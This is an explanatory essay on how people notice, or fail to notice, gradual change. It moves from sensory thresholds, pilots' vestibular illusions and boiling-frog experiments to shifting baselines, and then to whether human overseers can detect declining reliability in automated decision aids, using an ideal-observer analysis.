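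Part of the pattern in the table probably comes from the method. The pressure keeps rising while people decide whether they feel a change, and it rises further when the rate is high. From the second rate to the fifth, the reported increase grew by 5.6 grams while the rate grew by 5.5 grams a second, as would happen with a constant delay of about one second. Seashore subtracted an estimate of the time people took to speak but deliberately kept the time they took to perceive the change.

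A later experiment measured skin temperature thresholds with and without reaction time. With reaction time included, cooling thresholds rose steadily as the rate increased. With it excluded, rate did not affect cooling thresholds, but people needed a larger change to notice warming at 0.3 °C a second than at 1 °C a second. Both rates are above the 0.1 °C a second at which Kenshalo's curve levels off, so adaptation may affect the detection of warming at faster rates than his results from three subjects suggested.

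### Rolls that pilots do not feel

The inner ear detects rotation with the semicircular canals, three fluid-filled loops on each side of the head. When the head starts to turn, the fluid lags behind and bends a flexible partition. If the turning continues at a constant speed, the fluid catches up, the partition springs back, and the feeling of rotation fades. A pilot in cloud, who cannot see the horizon, can therefore enter a roll without feeling it.

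For a short movement, the partition bends in proportion to the head's final speed, which is the acceleration multiplied by its duration. A strong, brief acceleration is therefore as noticeable as a weaker, longer one that leads to the same speed. According to Mulder's law, a rule taught to pilots, the smallest noticeable speed is 2.5 degrees per second. If an aircraft accelerates into a roll at 8 degrees per second squared for a quarter of a second, it reaches only 2 degrees per second, so the pilot feels nothing. An acceleration of 1 degree per second squared would take two seconds to reach the same speed.

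Laboratory thresholds are similar. In 1989, Benson measured average thresholds of about 2.1 degrees per second for roll and between 1.2 and 1.6 for turning left or right, using movements that lasted about 3.3 seconds. *Noise and vestibular perception of passive self-motion* reports that thresholds can differ by a factor of up to 100 among healthy people of the same age. The threshold speed is fairly constant for movements of a second or less and higher for longer ones.

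The trade-off between acceleration and duration therefore fails when the acceleration is weak and prolonged, because the partition springs back while the speed is still building up. The equation for the skin describes this too, with rotation speed replacing temperature and acceleration replacing the warming rate. With a typical time constant of 15 seconds and a threshold of 2 degrees per second, the canals would never detect an acceleration below 0.13 degrees per second squared. At 0.1 degrees per second squared, an aircraft would roll through 45 degrees in half a minute without the canals detecting it, whereas Mulder's law would wrongly predict that the pilot notices after 25 seconds.

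On the ground, the otoliths, which are other organs in the inner ear, limit this error because they respond to the direction of gravity. *Impact of Canal-Otolith Integration on Postural Control* notes that the sense of a steady tilt does not depend on how quickly the tilt happened. People do need a larger tilt to notice it when it happens slowly, and *Self-motion perception is sensitized in vestibular migraine* found this in both healthy volunteers and patients. But the threshold stops rising once the movement takes more than about ten seconds, according to *Noise and vestibular perception of passive self-motion*.

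The otoliths are much less help in an aircraft. In a coordinated turn, gravity and the force of the turn combine to push the pilot straight down into the seat, just as gravity does in level flight, so the otoliths respond as if the pilot were upright. If the aircraft rolls into the turn slowly enough, the canals don't respond either.

Suppose one wing drops by 1 degree per second for 20 seconds, perhaps because of a slow autopilot failure. The aircraft is now banked at 20 degrees, but the pilot feels level. The pilot then notices the bank and rolls back at 10 degrees per second. The semicircular canals detect this faster movement easily, so the pilot feels banked 20 degrees the other way, although the aircraft is now level. A pilot who trusted this feeling would bank the aircraft again. Pilots call this false sense of tilt "the leans", and it is the most common form of spatial disorientation.

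The attitude indicator, or artificial horizon, prevents this mistake if the pilot looks at it. Its gyroscope keeps its orientation while the aircraft rolls around it, and the instrument displays the angle between the two. Because the gyroscope does not adapt to a gradual change, a bank of 20 degrees looks the same on the instrument whether the aircraft took two seconds or two minutes to reach it.

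### The boiling frog

In the popular story, a frog jumps out of boiling water but stays in cool water that is heated slowly, and boils to death without noticing the danger. The story goes back to real experiments. In 1869, the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that frogs stayed in slowly heated water if he had removed their brains, but an intact frog tried to escape when the water reached 25 °C. Heinzmann in 1872 and Fratscher in 1875 heated frogs much more slowly and reported that even intact ones stayed.

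Most modern accounts reject the boiling-frog story. In *Why can you boil a frog without it jumping out to safety*, Baird (2012) writes that a frog will try to leave uncomfortably hot water no matter how slowly it warms. Baird relies on a business magazine that interviewed scientists and ran its own test. The zoologist Victor Hutchison, who studied how amphibians cope with heat, also called the legend entirely incorrect. He described tests in which the water warms by about 1 °C a minute and the frogs become more and more active, then jump out if they can. In *Effects of dehydration on thermoregulatory behavior and thermal tolerance limits*, Guevara-Molina, Gomes and Camacho (2020) heated bullfrogs in a dry container instead of water.

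The experiments used very different heating rates:

| Experiment | Heating rate | What the frogs did |
|---|---|---|
| Goltz, 1869 | 3.8 °C a minute | Intact frog tried to escape at 25 °C |
| Tests described by Hutchison | about 1 °C a minute | Tried to escape |
| Fratscher, 1875, after enlarging the flame | 0.6 °C a minute | Became agitated and tried to escape |
| Guevara-Molina and colleagues | 0.17 to 0.87 °C a minute | All 15 normally hydrated frogs left |
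| Heinzmann, 1872 | 0.18 °C a minute | Did not try to escape |
| Fratscher, 1875, two slowest trials | 0.12 to 0.13 °C a minute | Stayed and eventually stopped breathing |

The physiologist William Sedgwick argued in the 1880s that differences in heating rate explained the conflicting results. The psychologist Edward Scripture made the claim more dramatic in 1897, writing that a live frog "can actually be boiled without a movement". He cited a trial in which the water warmed by 0.002 °C a second for two and a half hours, a total of only 18 °C. Fratscher's frogs were in water at 36.5 to 38 °C when the trials ended, and heating the water to boiling at 0.002 °C a second would have taken about 11 hours.

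The popular boiling-frog story is false, because a frog dropped into boiling water dies instead of jumping out, and frogs in gradually heated water usually try to leave. It is harder to dismiss the narrower claim that a frog may stay put if the heating is slow enough. Heating in Hutchison's tests was about eight times as fast as in Fratscher's slowest trials, so the tests do not show that frogs try to leave no matter how slowly the water is heated. The bullfrog experiment is stronger evidence against the narrower claim because its slowest heating rate was close to Heinzmann's, but the frogs were not in water.

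Even if Fratscher's observations were accurate, they would not show that the frogs felt nothing, since a frog may stay still because the heat has weakened it. In the bullfrog experiment, every normally hydrated frog left the container, but 8 of 15 severely dehydrated frogs stayed and died under the same heating. The hydrated frogs left at an average body temperature of 35.9 °C regardless of the heating rate, which suggests they were responding to the temperature itself and not to how fast it was rising.

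### From sense organs to judgments of quality

People have no sense organ for the accuracy of a search result or the helpfulness of an answer, so none of these thresholds gives the rate at which a decline in quality becomes noticeable. The skin also adapts within half an hour and the semicircular canals within about a minute, so neither kind of adaptation could hide a slowdown that develops over a year.

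Seashore attributed the effect of rate to general mental factors in the perception of weak stimuli, so he believed it was common to all the senses. Even if he was right, users have to infer a rise in the share of useless search results from many searches, so it is not a weak stimulus.

The model of adaptation may still apply to judgments of quality. It predicts that a change of any size can go unnoticed if the level people compare it with keeps up closely enough. If a user's idea of normal quality follows recent experience, a slow enough decline could go unnoticed for the same mathematical reason, over months instead of minutes. Experiments on skin and the inner ear cannot show whether people's standards move this way.

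People judging quality may also lack the protection that pain provides. Pain begins at about 45 °C whatever the skin's starting temperature, so people who have adapted to mild warmth still have some protection against burns. Some declines in quality have a similar limit, since hardly anyone would tolerate a page that took a minute to load, however gradually it had slowed. But a wrong answer that looks right causes no discomfort, even when such answers become twice as common.

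## Does the standard of comparison move along with the change?

Suppose a service loses 1% of its current quality fifty times in a row. It then has 0.99^50, or about 60.5%, of its original quality. An observer who can detect a 5% fall might notice this loss early or never, depending on which earlier state they use as the reference.

Whether observers with the same 5% threshold notice a 1% loss of quality at each step depends on which earlier state they compare with. Those who compare each step with the one before notice nothing, because the difference is always 1%. Those who compare with the start notice at the sixth step, when the total loss rises from 4.9% to 5.9%. Those who compare with the state five steps earlier never notice, because that difference stays at 4.9%, but comparing with the state six steps earlier would be enough.

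### A reference that follows recent experience

People may judge the present against something like an average of their past experience, with recent days counting for more, and probably not against one particular day. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates what would follow.

Let q be the quality of the service, which falls at a steady rate r, and let m be the remembered reference. Suppose that, as in the earlier model of the skin's adaptation to warmth, m moves towards q at a speed proportional to the gap between them:

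dm/dt = (q − m) / T

The time constant T describes how slowly the reference moves. After a sudden change, the reference covers about 63% of the distance to the new level in time T. If the reference starts out equal to the quality, the gap after time t is

m − q = rT · (1 − e^(−t/T))

The gap therefore never exceeds rT.

If a service starts at 100 points and loses 0.1 points a day, a user who notices a gap of 5 points and has a fixed reference of 100 will notice the decline on day 50. If the user's reference instead follows the quality with a time constant of 30 days, the gap settles at 3 points. After 400 days, the quality has fallen to 60 but the reference has fallen to 63, so the service still seems close to normal.

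The critical rate is the threshold divided by T, here 5/30, or about 0.17 points a day. The user never notices a steady decline slower than that, however long it lasts. The table shows how the result depends on T when the service loses 0.1 points a day.

| Time constant of the reference | Largest possible gap | Day the user notices | Points lost by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3 points | never | – |
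| 50 days | 5 points | never | – |
| 60 days | 6 points | 108 | 10.8 |
| 100 days | 10 points | 69 | 6.9 |
| 365 days | 36.5 points | 54 | 5.4 |
| Fixed reference | no limit | 50 | 5.0 |

The user doesn't need a long memory to notice the decline. With a time constant T of 100 days, the user notices it less than three weeks later than with a perfect memory of the start. The user misses the decline entirely only when T is 50 days or less.

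The search service in the earlier example slowed by 5 milliseconds a week, and its user had a threshold of 100 milliseconds, so the critical time constant for that user is 20 weeks. But a real user sometimes reports gaps smaller than the threshold. With a time constant of 8 weeks, the gap would settle at 40 milliseconds, which this user reports 9.5% of the time. The company would get four or five reports in a year, which it could hardly distinguish from the about three false alarms it would get if the service had not slowed at all.

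Sudden changes are much easier to notice in the model. If the service lost 40 points overnight, the user would notice at once, and the gap would stay above 5 points for about two months. If someone restored the original quality after 400 days of slow decline, the user would see a jump to 37 points above their reference. Viewers of the rotating scene likewise noticed when it jumped back.

Serial dependence could also shrink the gap, but the model leaves it out and assumes that the user perceives the present correctly.

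### How the meaning of "blue" shifted

A moving standard can also affect what people count as a failure. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) tested whether people change the boundary of a category when its examples become rarer. In the first of seven studies, participants saw 1,000 dots that ranged from very purple to very blue. Each dot appeared alone for half a second, and participants said whether it was blue.

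For the first 200 dots, half came from the blue end of the range. One group continued to see this mixture. For the other group, the share of dots from the blue end fell in stages to 6% by the 351st dot and stayed there. By the end, this group was calling dots blue that it had earlier called not blue. The other studies varied the procedure:

| Study | People | What changed | Judgments of borderline cases |
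|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | Blue dots fell from 50% to 6% | More called blue |
| 2 | 39 | Same fall, with a warning that blue dots would become rarer | More called blue |
| 3 | 91 | Same fall, some people told or paid to be consistent | More called blue |
| 4 | 37 | Same fall, either in stages or all at once | More called blue |
| 5 | 22 | Blue dots rose from 6% to 50% | Fewer called blue |
| 6 | 48 | Threatening faces fell from 50% to 6% | More called a threat |
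| 7 | 84 | Unethical research proposals fell from 33% to 4% | More rejected |

In Study 3, the researchers told some people to give the same answer if they saw the same dot again. They gave others the same instruction and offered them a $10 bonus if they were among the five most consistent participants. They measured how much each group's judgments shifted relative to a group that saw a constant mixture. The shift was 22.0 for people with no instructions about consistency, 27.8 for those told to be consistent and 15.3 for those also offered the bonus. The instruction alone did not reduce the shift. The bonus group's shift was about 30% smaller than that of the group with no such instructions, but a small chance of $10 is a weak incentive, and a larger incentive might have reduced the shift further.

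Study 5 is the closest to a decline in quality, because the thing people were looking for became more common. Suppose 5 searches in 100 give a useless first result in January and another 10 give a mediocre one. A user who counts half of the mediocre results as failures counts 10 failures. By December, 10 results are useless and 20 are mediocre. If the user no longer counts mediocre results as failures, the total is still 10, although the service has become much worse. This is an extreme case, and the increase from 6% to 50% in Study 5 was far larger than the search service's increase in useless results from 5% to 10%.

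The model also leaves out a limit found in the experiments. Judgments changed mainly for colours in the middle of the range, and people kept calling very blue dots blue. The user in the example would likewise still recognise a completely useless result.

Levari and colleagues could not calculate sensitivity or the response criterion in the usual way, because there is no correct answer to whether a bluish-purple dot is blue. Their results therefore don't show whether the dots came to look different or whether people became more willing to call them blue. Either change would affect a user's count of failures.

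One explanation is range-frequency theory, which holds that people judge an item both by where it falls between the most extreme items they have seen and by how it ranks among recent ones. When most dots are purple, a borderline dot ranks among the bluest. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor review a later experiment by Levari that supports this explanation. Widening the range of the rarer category, so that borderline items no longer seemed extreme, reduced or eliminated the effect.

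Albrecht and Spektor doubt that the effect is universal. They point to experiments in which people's judgments of women's body size shifted but their judgments of men's did not, a difference the theory does not explain. A study of symptoms, *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, found only a small effect.

### When the standard stays put or moves the other way

In Levari's experiments, the groups that saw a constant mixture gave nearly identical answers at the start and end of up to 1,000 trials. People's standards therefore don't shift just because they have been judging for a long time.

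In visual search, where people look for a target among other items, standards usually move in the opposite direction. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, with a large average shift in criterion of 1.8 standard deviations. Their sensitivity did not change reliably. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

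Feedback seems to explain much of this conflict. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) compared the two effects in simple categorisation tasks. Without feedback, people widened the category as its examples became rare, as in the original experiments. When people were told after each answer whether they were right, they became more reluctant to use the category. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people who keep answering "no" without feedback begin to doubt their idea of the target, while people who keep hearing that "no" was correct learn that targets are rare.

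In more realistic tasks, withholding feedback often leaves the standard roughly where it was. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people looked for road hazards or cancerous blood cells. Without feedback, rarity did not reliably shift people's standard in either direction, and for the blood cells this held for both experts and novices. Expertise did matter in *Hip fracture or not?*, a study of X-ray diagnosis. When fractures were rare, novices reported them more readily and experts less readily, although the difference between the groups was only just statistically significant.

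If feedback works the same way when failures become more common, it should make people more willing to report failures as a service gets worse. A search user gets this feedback only for some failures. The user notices a dead link on clicking it but may never learn that a plausible answer was wrong.

### Gradual and sudden changes

In the model, the user easily notices a sudden fall but later gets used to it. Study 4 of Levari's series is consistent with the user getting used to it, because people's concept of blue shifted by about the same amount whether blue dots became rare gradually or all at once. The study does not test whether a sudden fall is easy to notice, since it recorded how people classified the dots and not whether they noticed that the mixture had changed.

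A well-known experiment on misconduct compared reactions to gradual and sudden change, but its result is not reliable. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, asked 76 people to approve or reject estimates of the money in a jar. The true amount stayed close to $10. The estimates jumped to $14 in the eleventh round for half of the participants and rose towards $14 by 40 cents a round for the other half. Participants earned money by approving high estimates but risked a penalty if a random check found the estimate too far off. The paper reported that people accepted inflated estimates more often when the inflation was gradual.

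Harvard later investigated Gino's work and found that she had committed academic misconduct, according to The Harvard Crimson. She denies it. Particle.news' *Harvard Revokes Francesca Gino's Tenure Over Data Manipulation Allegations* dates the studies in question to between 2012 and 2020, which would exclude the 2009 paper. Even so, that paper should not count as evidence that people overlook gradual misconduct. According to Bazerman's entry on Many Co-Authors, a website that records where the data in Gino's joint papers came from, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four of the paper's experiments, and Bazerman has never had the raw data. He also took part in a direct replication that did not confirm the original result, and wrote in February 2025 that he no longer stands by the paper's claims.

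*The Road to Bribery and Corruption* reports four experiments on people's own conduct. Participants were more likely to commit severe corruption when they had the opportunity straight away than when they had first engaged in minor corruption. This counts against the idea that people slide into serious misconduct by small steps, but it doesn't show whether they would overlook such a slide in someone else.

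### How quickly unusual weather becomes normal

The best evidence on how fast a standard moves over years comes from research on weather. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, analysed 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between 2014 and 2016. They counted the posts about weather in each county and week, and treated the count as a measure of how remarkable people found the temperature. Some places and seasons had warmed or cooled much more than others since the 1980s, so the researchers could compare people who faced similar temperatures but had experienced different temperatures in recent years.

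Unusually cold weeks in the colder months prompted more posts about the weather. But the extra posts stopped once a county had experienced the same unusual cold for more than five years in a row. Unusual heat in humid places seemed to become unremarkable even faster, but the estimates were less precise.

Moore and colleagues estimated from the cold weeks that people judge the weather against what they experienced between two and eight years earlier, with the weather two to four years earlier counting most. In the illustrative model, by contrast, yesterday counts most. But whenever the reference is an average of past levels, the gap between it and the present level during a long, steady change equals the rate of change multiplied by the average age of the experiences in the reference. If a place warms by 0.05 °C a year and those experiences are four years old on average, the weather will seem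 only 0.2 °C warmer than normal, even after a century in which it has warmed by 5 °C.

The researchers made a similar calculation using 40 climate simulations with high greenhouse gas emissions. Temperatures rose a great deal during this century compared with 1981 to 2010, but they stayed only slightly above the moving standard. By that standard, about a quarter of years seemed cooler than normal.

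People might have stopped commenting on extreme temperatures because they had found ways to cope with them. To test this, the researchers measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made these posts more negative even after five to ten years of exposure, long after people had stopped remarking on the temperature. People were apparently still suffering from conditions that no longer surprised them. Users of a declining service might likewise stop complaining while it still frustrates them.

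These results describe counties, so they do not directly measure any individual's memory. A county's residents and Twitter users change over five years. People may also remember that winters used to be milder but no longer consider the cold worth mentioning. In that case, their willingness to comment would have changed, but their standard of comparison would not.

Moore and colleagues also caution that storms, floods and other acute events may be harder to get used to than average temperatures. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* reports a survey that partly supports this. People who had experienced more record-breaking hot days in 2022 were more likely to rate that year's daytime heat as worse than in previous years. The effect was small, with about 12 record days needed to raise the average rating by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Still,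 a record exceeds all past values, so it will be above any average of past days that people compare it with.

### Shifting baselines in ecology

Ecologists use the term shifting baseline syndrome for a gradual lowering of what people regard as a normal natural environment. The idea came from fisheries research in 1995. Bradshaw (2011), in *Classics*, quotes a later distinction between two forms of the syndrome. In generational amnesia, people base their idea of normal on their own experience and do not pass it on, so each generation starts from a poorer environment. In personal amnesia, people update their idea of normal and come to believe conditions have always been as they are now. Only personal amnesia matches the moving reference in the model.

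Most of the evidence concerns differences between generations. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies. In 55 (86%) of the 64 measures that pointed clearly in one direction, older people remembered a better environment or perceived more change than younger people did. Every study compared people of different ages at one point in time rather than following the same people over the years, so the review can't show whether any individual's standard moved.

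The age difference is evidence against the strongest version of the model. If everyone's reference depended only on the last few years, older and younger people living in the same place would have roughly the same reference. Older people seem to retain something of the earlier state, even if their memory of it has partly shifted. Some may also remember a decline that never happened, but Soga and Gaston think this is unlikely to have affected the results much, because nearly all the studies took place where the environment really was deteriorating.

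Personal amnesia is harder to establish, because a researcher needs to know both what a person remembers and what conditions were actually like. The researchers who drew the distinction reported both forms in 2009, partly from a study of birds around a village. But someone who wrongly says that a bird has always been rare may have updated their memory or may never have paid attention to that bird. Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* includes the research team's warning that time can distort memories and that memories are no substitute for long-term monitoring.

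Knowledge and experience may help keep a standard stable. Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020) describes a survey that compared hundreds of UK residents' beliefs about ten bird species with historical records. Younger people were generally worse at recognising how the populations had changed, but knowledge and personal experience of nature helped close the gap.

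Among professionals, the gap between more and less experienced people may be negligible. Jones, Turvey and Papworth (2021), in *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome*, asked managers of UK nature reserves how abundant six bird species were, could be and should be. Managers with more experience did not give significantly different answers from those with less. The differences were too small to matter much in practice, even if a larger study had confirmed them. Perhaps the managers relied on written records of past bird counts, which don't change as the birds decline.

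## Can people tell from scattered errors that a system has become less reliable?

When each output of a machine is simply right or wrong, a fall in reliability from 90% to 80% shows up only in the error rate. An overseer has to estimate that rate from many outputs, and chance makes the estimate imprecise.

### An inspector that silently got worse

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, measured how far reliability has to fall before people report the drop. Sixty people worked with an automated inspector that looked for scratches on smartphone screens. In each of 12 scenarios, they first saw 60 to 100 outputs and learned the inspector's reliability, which was either 75% or 90%. They then checked another 100 outputs without being told whether reliability was unchanged, 5 points lower or 10 points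 lower. Participants pressed a "Failure" button when they first judged that the inspector had become worse and stayed worse.

The researchers fitted a psychometric function for the chance that a participant had pressed the button by a given point:

P(report) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b · loss))

Here, a sets how often people report a failure when there is no loss, and b sets how quickly reports increase with each point of loss. The detection threshold, the loss at which P is 50%, is −a/b. After 20 outputs, it was 18.2 points for an inspector that started at 75% and 15.7 points for one that started at 90%. Both figures are extrapolations, because no inspector lost more than 10 points. After 100 outputs, the thresholds fell to 2.5 and 4.6 points, respectively.

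A threshold of 2.5 percentage points looks implausibly low. An inspector whose accuracy falls from 75% to 72.5% makes two or three more errors per 100 outputs, but chance alone moves the number of errors up or down by about four, so nobody could reliably detect the fall from that many outputs.

False reports explain most of the puzzle. For the 75% start, the fitted value of a after 100 outputs was −0.788, so the chance of a report with no loss was 1 / (1 + e^0.788), or about 31%. For the 90% start, a was −2.359, which gives about 9%. At the 75% start, false reports therefore accounted for 31 of the 50 percentage points needed to reach the threshold. If people had watched long enough for false reports alone to reach 50%, the threshold would have been zero, even for someone who had noticed nothing.

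The correction for guessing used in the film experiments also applies here. It gives the size of loss at which half of the people who would not have pressed the button without a loss do press it. The table shows this loss for the fitted curves, with the value for the 75% start first in each cell and the value for the 90% start second.

| Outputs checked | False reports with no loss | Threshold as published | Threshold after correction |
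|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% / 0.6% | 18.2 / 15.7 points | 18.3 / 15.7 points |
| 40 | 7% / 2% | 10.1 / 9.7 | 10.6 / 9.8 |
| 60 | 14% / 4% | 6.4 / 7.1 | 7.4 / 7.3 |
| 80 | 22% / 6% | 4.1 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 5.9 |
| 100 | 31% / 9% | 2.5 / 4.6 | 4.6 / 4.9 |

The corrected thresholds still fall as people see more outputs, so participants were gathering evidence, but the difference between the two starting levels almost disappears. Tan and colleagues conclude that people need a larger loss to report a failure when an inspector starts out more reliable, and suggest that high early reliability makes them treat the first errors as bad luck. That may correctly describe participants' response criterion, but it does not mean they were worse at telling a decline from no decline. In the original report of the experiment, by three of the same researchers, people responded more slowly but more accurately when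 the inspector had started at 90%.

These percentages describe a typical participant, but participants varied widely. When the system started at 75% and did not decline, someone one standard deviation more willing to report than average had a 75% chance of making a false report within 100 outputs, while someone one standard deviation less willing had a 6% chance. Averaged over all participants, the false report rates are roughly 37% and 18%. The analysis also treats the five stages of each scenario as separate observations, although a person who has pressed the button by output 40 has necessarily pressed it by output 60. The published margins of error are therefore probably too narrow.

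In this experiment, reliability dropped in one step between training and monitoring. Participants knew when to start looking and had just seen the system in its earlier state, unlike people who oversee a system that drifts for months.

### Estimates that lag behind

Researchers can also ask people how reliable they think a system is. Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) did this in *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, where participants classified ships with the help of automated advice. After each ship, participants learned whether the advice had been right, then estimated the chance that the next piece of advice would be right. In one experiment, the advice's reliability switched between 95% and 55% every 40 ships. In another, it fell from 90% to 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 ships and then returned to 90%.

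People's estimates moved in the right direction but lagged behind the automation's actual reliability. After a period of low reliability, people still underestimated the automation even when it was performing well again. In an earlier experiment by the same team, reliability moved from 90% or 60% to 75%, and estimates again approached the true level without fully reaching it. People learned the overall rate slowly in these experiments, even though the most recent result, such as a single error, had a large effect on their estimates.

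A simple learning model called the delta rule shows why it is hard to avoid both problems:

new estimate = old estimate + k · (latest result − old estimate)

The latest result is 1 if the advice was right and 0 if it was wrong, and k is the learning rate. The estimate is the moving reference from the earlier model of a declining service, updated after each output. If k is 0.1, the estimate moves nearly two-thirds of the way to a new reliability within 10 outputs. But a single error lowers an estimate of 90% to 81%, and when reliability is steady at 90%, chance typically moves the estimate about 7 points in either direction. If k is 0.02, one error lowers the estimate by less than 2 points and chance typically moves it about 3 points, but it needs about 50 outputs to move as far towards a new reliability. No value of k makes the estimate both quick to respond and steady, so a 5-point fall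 will be hard to recognise quickly in either case.

How people use a system is also a poor guide to whether they have noticed a decline. Hutchinson and colleagues found that people accepted advice more often when they thought the automation was more reliable than they were. After people had experienced low reliability, however, their acceptance of advice matched their estimates of the automation's reliability less closely.

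Ratings of trust have a similar weakness. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* builds on an experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues in which reliability changed by 10 percentage points after every 50 trials, falling from 100% to 50% for one group and rising from 50% to 100% for the other. Trust declined in both groups, so the decline in the first is not good evidence that people had noticed the automation getting worse. Participants received no feedback about whether the advice was right, and they could not check it well themselves because the task was too hard. They had to judge whether blue or orange squares made up 51% of a picture. In a further group that started at 70% reliability, trust did rise as the automation improved.

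An unnoticed error looks like a correct output, so it matters how easily people can spot errors. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines both how easy errors are to spot and how much experience people have with a system. It assesses the sensitivity and calibration of people's estimates. For example, a person whose estimates fall whenever reliability falls, but are always 10 points too low, is sensitive to changes but badly calibrated.

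### How quickly could anyone tell?

In statistics, an ideal observer is an imaginary observer who makes the best possible use of the evidence. This observer sees and remembers every error and knows the error rates before and after the decline. Any delay before it notices the decline comes from the evidence, so better attention or memory cannot remove it.

If an inspector's reliability falls from 90% to 80%, the probability of an error rises from 0.10 to 0.20, and the probability of a correct output falls from 0.90 to 0.80. An error is therefore twice as probable if the fall has happened, and a correct output is 0.89 times as probable. An observer can combine the evidence from several independent outputs by multiplying these factors, which are called likelihood ratios.

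Adding is easier than multiplying, so statisticians take logarithms. The log-likelihood ratio is

- ln(0.20 / 0.10) = +0.693 for an error
- ln(0.80 / 0.90) = −0.118 for a correct output

An error is therefore evidence of a decline, and about six correct outputs cancel that evidence. The observer keeps a running total of the evidence. A total of ln 100, or 4.605, means that the outputs are 100 times as probable if the inspector has declined as they are if it has not.

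A plain running total has a flaw when nobody knows when the decline might begin. During a long period of good performance, the total would sink far below zero, and after a decline it would first have to climb all the way back. The statistician E. S. Page published a solution in 1954, the cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, which is now common in industrial control charts. It works as follows:

1. Start the total at zero.
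2. After each output, add its log-likelihood ratio.
3. If the total is below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Report a decline when the total reaches the chosen threshold.

Here are six outputs from the inspector:

| Output | Result | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | −0.118 | 0 (after reset) |
| 2 | Error | +0.693 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Correct | −0.118 | 0.58 |
| 4 | Correct | −0.118 | 0.46 |
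| 5 | Error | +0.693 | 1.15 |
| 6 | Correct | −0.118 | 1.03 |

Because of the reset, past good performance never offsets evidence of a new decline. A delta-rule learner also gives older results less weight, but at the same rate whether or not anything has changed.

Once reliability has fallen to 80%, one output in five is an error. On average, each output then adds

0.20 × 0.693 − 0.80 × 0.118 = 0.0444

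to the total. At that pace, it takes about 4.605 / 0.0444, or 104 outputs, to reach a threshold of ln 100. This is an approximation. The resets shorten the average wait, and the total usually overshoots the threshold slightly, which lengthens it. Together they make the true average perhaps 15 to 20% shorter.

The same calculation for other declines gives:

| Fall in reliability | An error adds | A correct output subtracts | Average gain per output | Outputs needed |
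|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 0.693 | 0.118 | 0.0444 | 104 |
| 90% to 85% | 0.405 | 0.057 | 0.0122 | 376 |
| 75% to 65% | 0.336 | 0.143 | 0.0247 | 186 |
| 75% to 70% | 0.182 | 0.069 | 0.0064 | 719 |
| 95% to 90% | 0.693 | 0.054 | 0.0207 | 223 |
| 99% to 98% | 0.693 | 0.010 | 0.0039 | 1,177 |

Halving the size of a fall in accuracy makes it take almost four times as long to detect. A fall of 5 points is easier to detect from 90% than from 75%, because it raises the number of errors by half instead of by a fifth. But a doubled error rate takes longer to detect in a more reliable system, because errors are rarer. Someone overseeing a system that is right 99% of the time would need to see well over a thousand outputs to tell that it now fails twice as often.

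The observer can report sooner by lowering the threshold, but this produces more false alarms. A threshold of ln 10 instead of ln 100 would halve all of these waits. When the observer is watching for a fall from 90% to 80%, the ln 100 threshold produces a false alarm only once in every few thousand outputs from an inspector that has not declined.

Missed errors also delay detection. If an overseer notices only half of the inspector's errors, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% looks like a fall from 95% to 90%, and the expected wait before detection rises from 104 outputs to 223.

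A gradual decline is even harder to detect. In the search service from the earlier example, the share of useless first results rose from 5% to 10% over a year. If it had doubled overnight, an ideal observer would have needed about 223 searches. When the rise is steady, the early searches provide almost no evidence because the failure rate has barely changed. The observer would need about 630 searches spread evenly over the year, or 12 a week, for the expected evidence to reach ln 100 by the end. Even that figure assumes a perfect record of failures and advance knowledge of how the decline would unfold.

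### How close people come to the limit

In Tan's experiment, people checked only 100 outputs in each scenario. An observer who required odds of 100 to 1 would often have reached the end without an answer, even for the largest fall from 90%, and would rarely have detected a fall from 75% to 70%. Participants answered sooner because they accepted weaker evidence. If an observer requires fixed odds and starts counting at a known moment, the chance of ever making a false report is at most 1 divided by those odds. An ideal observer with the participants' false report rate of 31% could therefore have required odds of at most about 3 to 1. For a rate of 9%, the limit is about 12 to 1.

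A fair comparison gives the ideal observer the same 100 outputs and the same rate of false reports. The best strategy is then to count the errors and report a decline if the count passes a fixed limit. If errors occur independently, the results are:

| Change in reliability | Reports by a typical participant | Reports by the best possible observer |
|---|---|---|
| 75%, no change | 31% | 31% |
| 75% to 70% | 68% | 73% |
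| 75% to 65% | 91% | 95% |
| 90%, no change | 9% | 9% |
| 90% to 85% | 55% | 57% |
| 90% to 80% | 94% | 93% |

A typical participant missed 45% of the falls in reliability from 90% to 85%, and the best possible observer would have missed 43%. On these figures, nearly all of the misses occurred because there were too few outputs to reveal the fall. Showing participants more outputs could have prevented many of these misses, but more vigilance could have prevented very few without adding false reports.

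The match is suspiciously close, though. In the last row, participants seem to beat the best possible observer, which is impossible, although an error in the fitted curve could easily account for a single point. More importantly, the ideal observer knows the starting error rate exactly, while participants had to learn it during training. An observer who estimated it from only 60 independent outputs would catch fewer than 60% of the falls from 75% to 70% and fewer than 40% of those from 90% to 85%. Participants caught more. Perhaps the inspector's errors were more evenly spaced than chance would produce, which is plausible because Tan and colleagues call them only partly random. In that case, a perfect counter would do better than the table's ideal observer, and participants were further from the limit than they appear.

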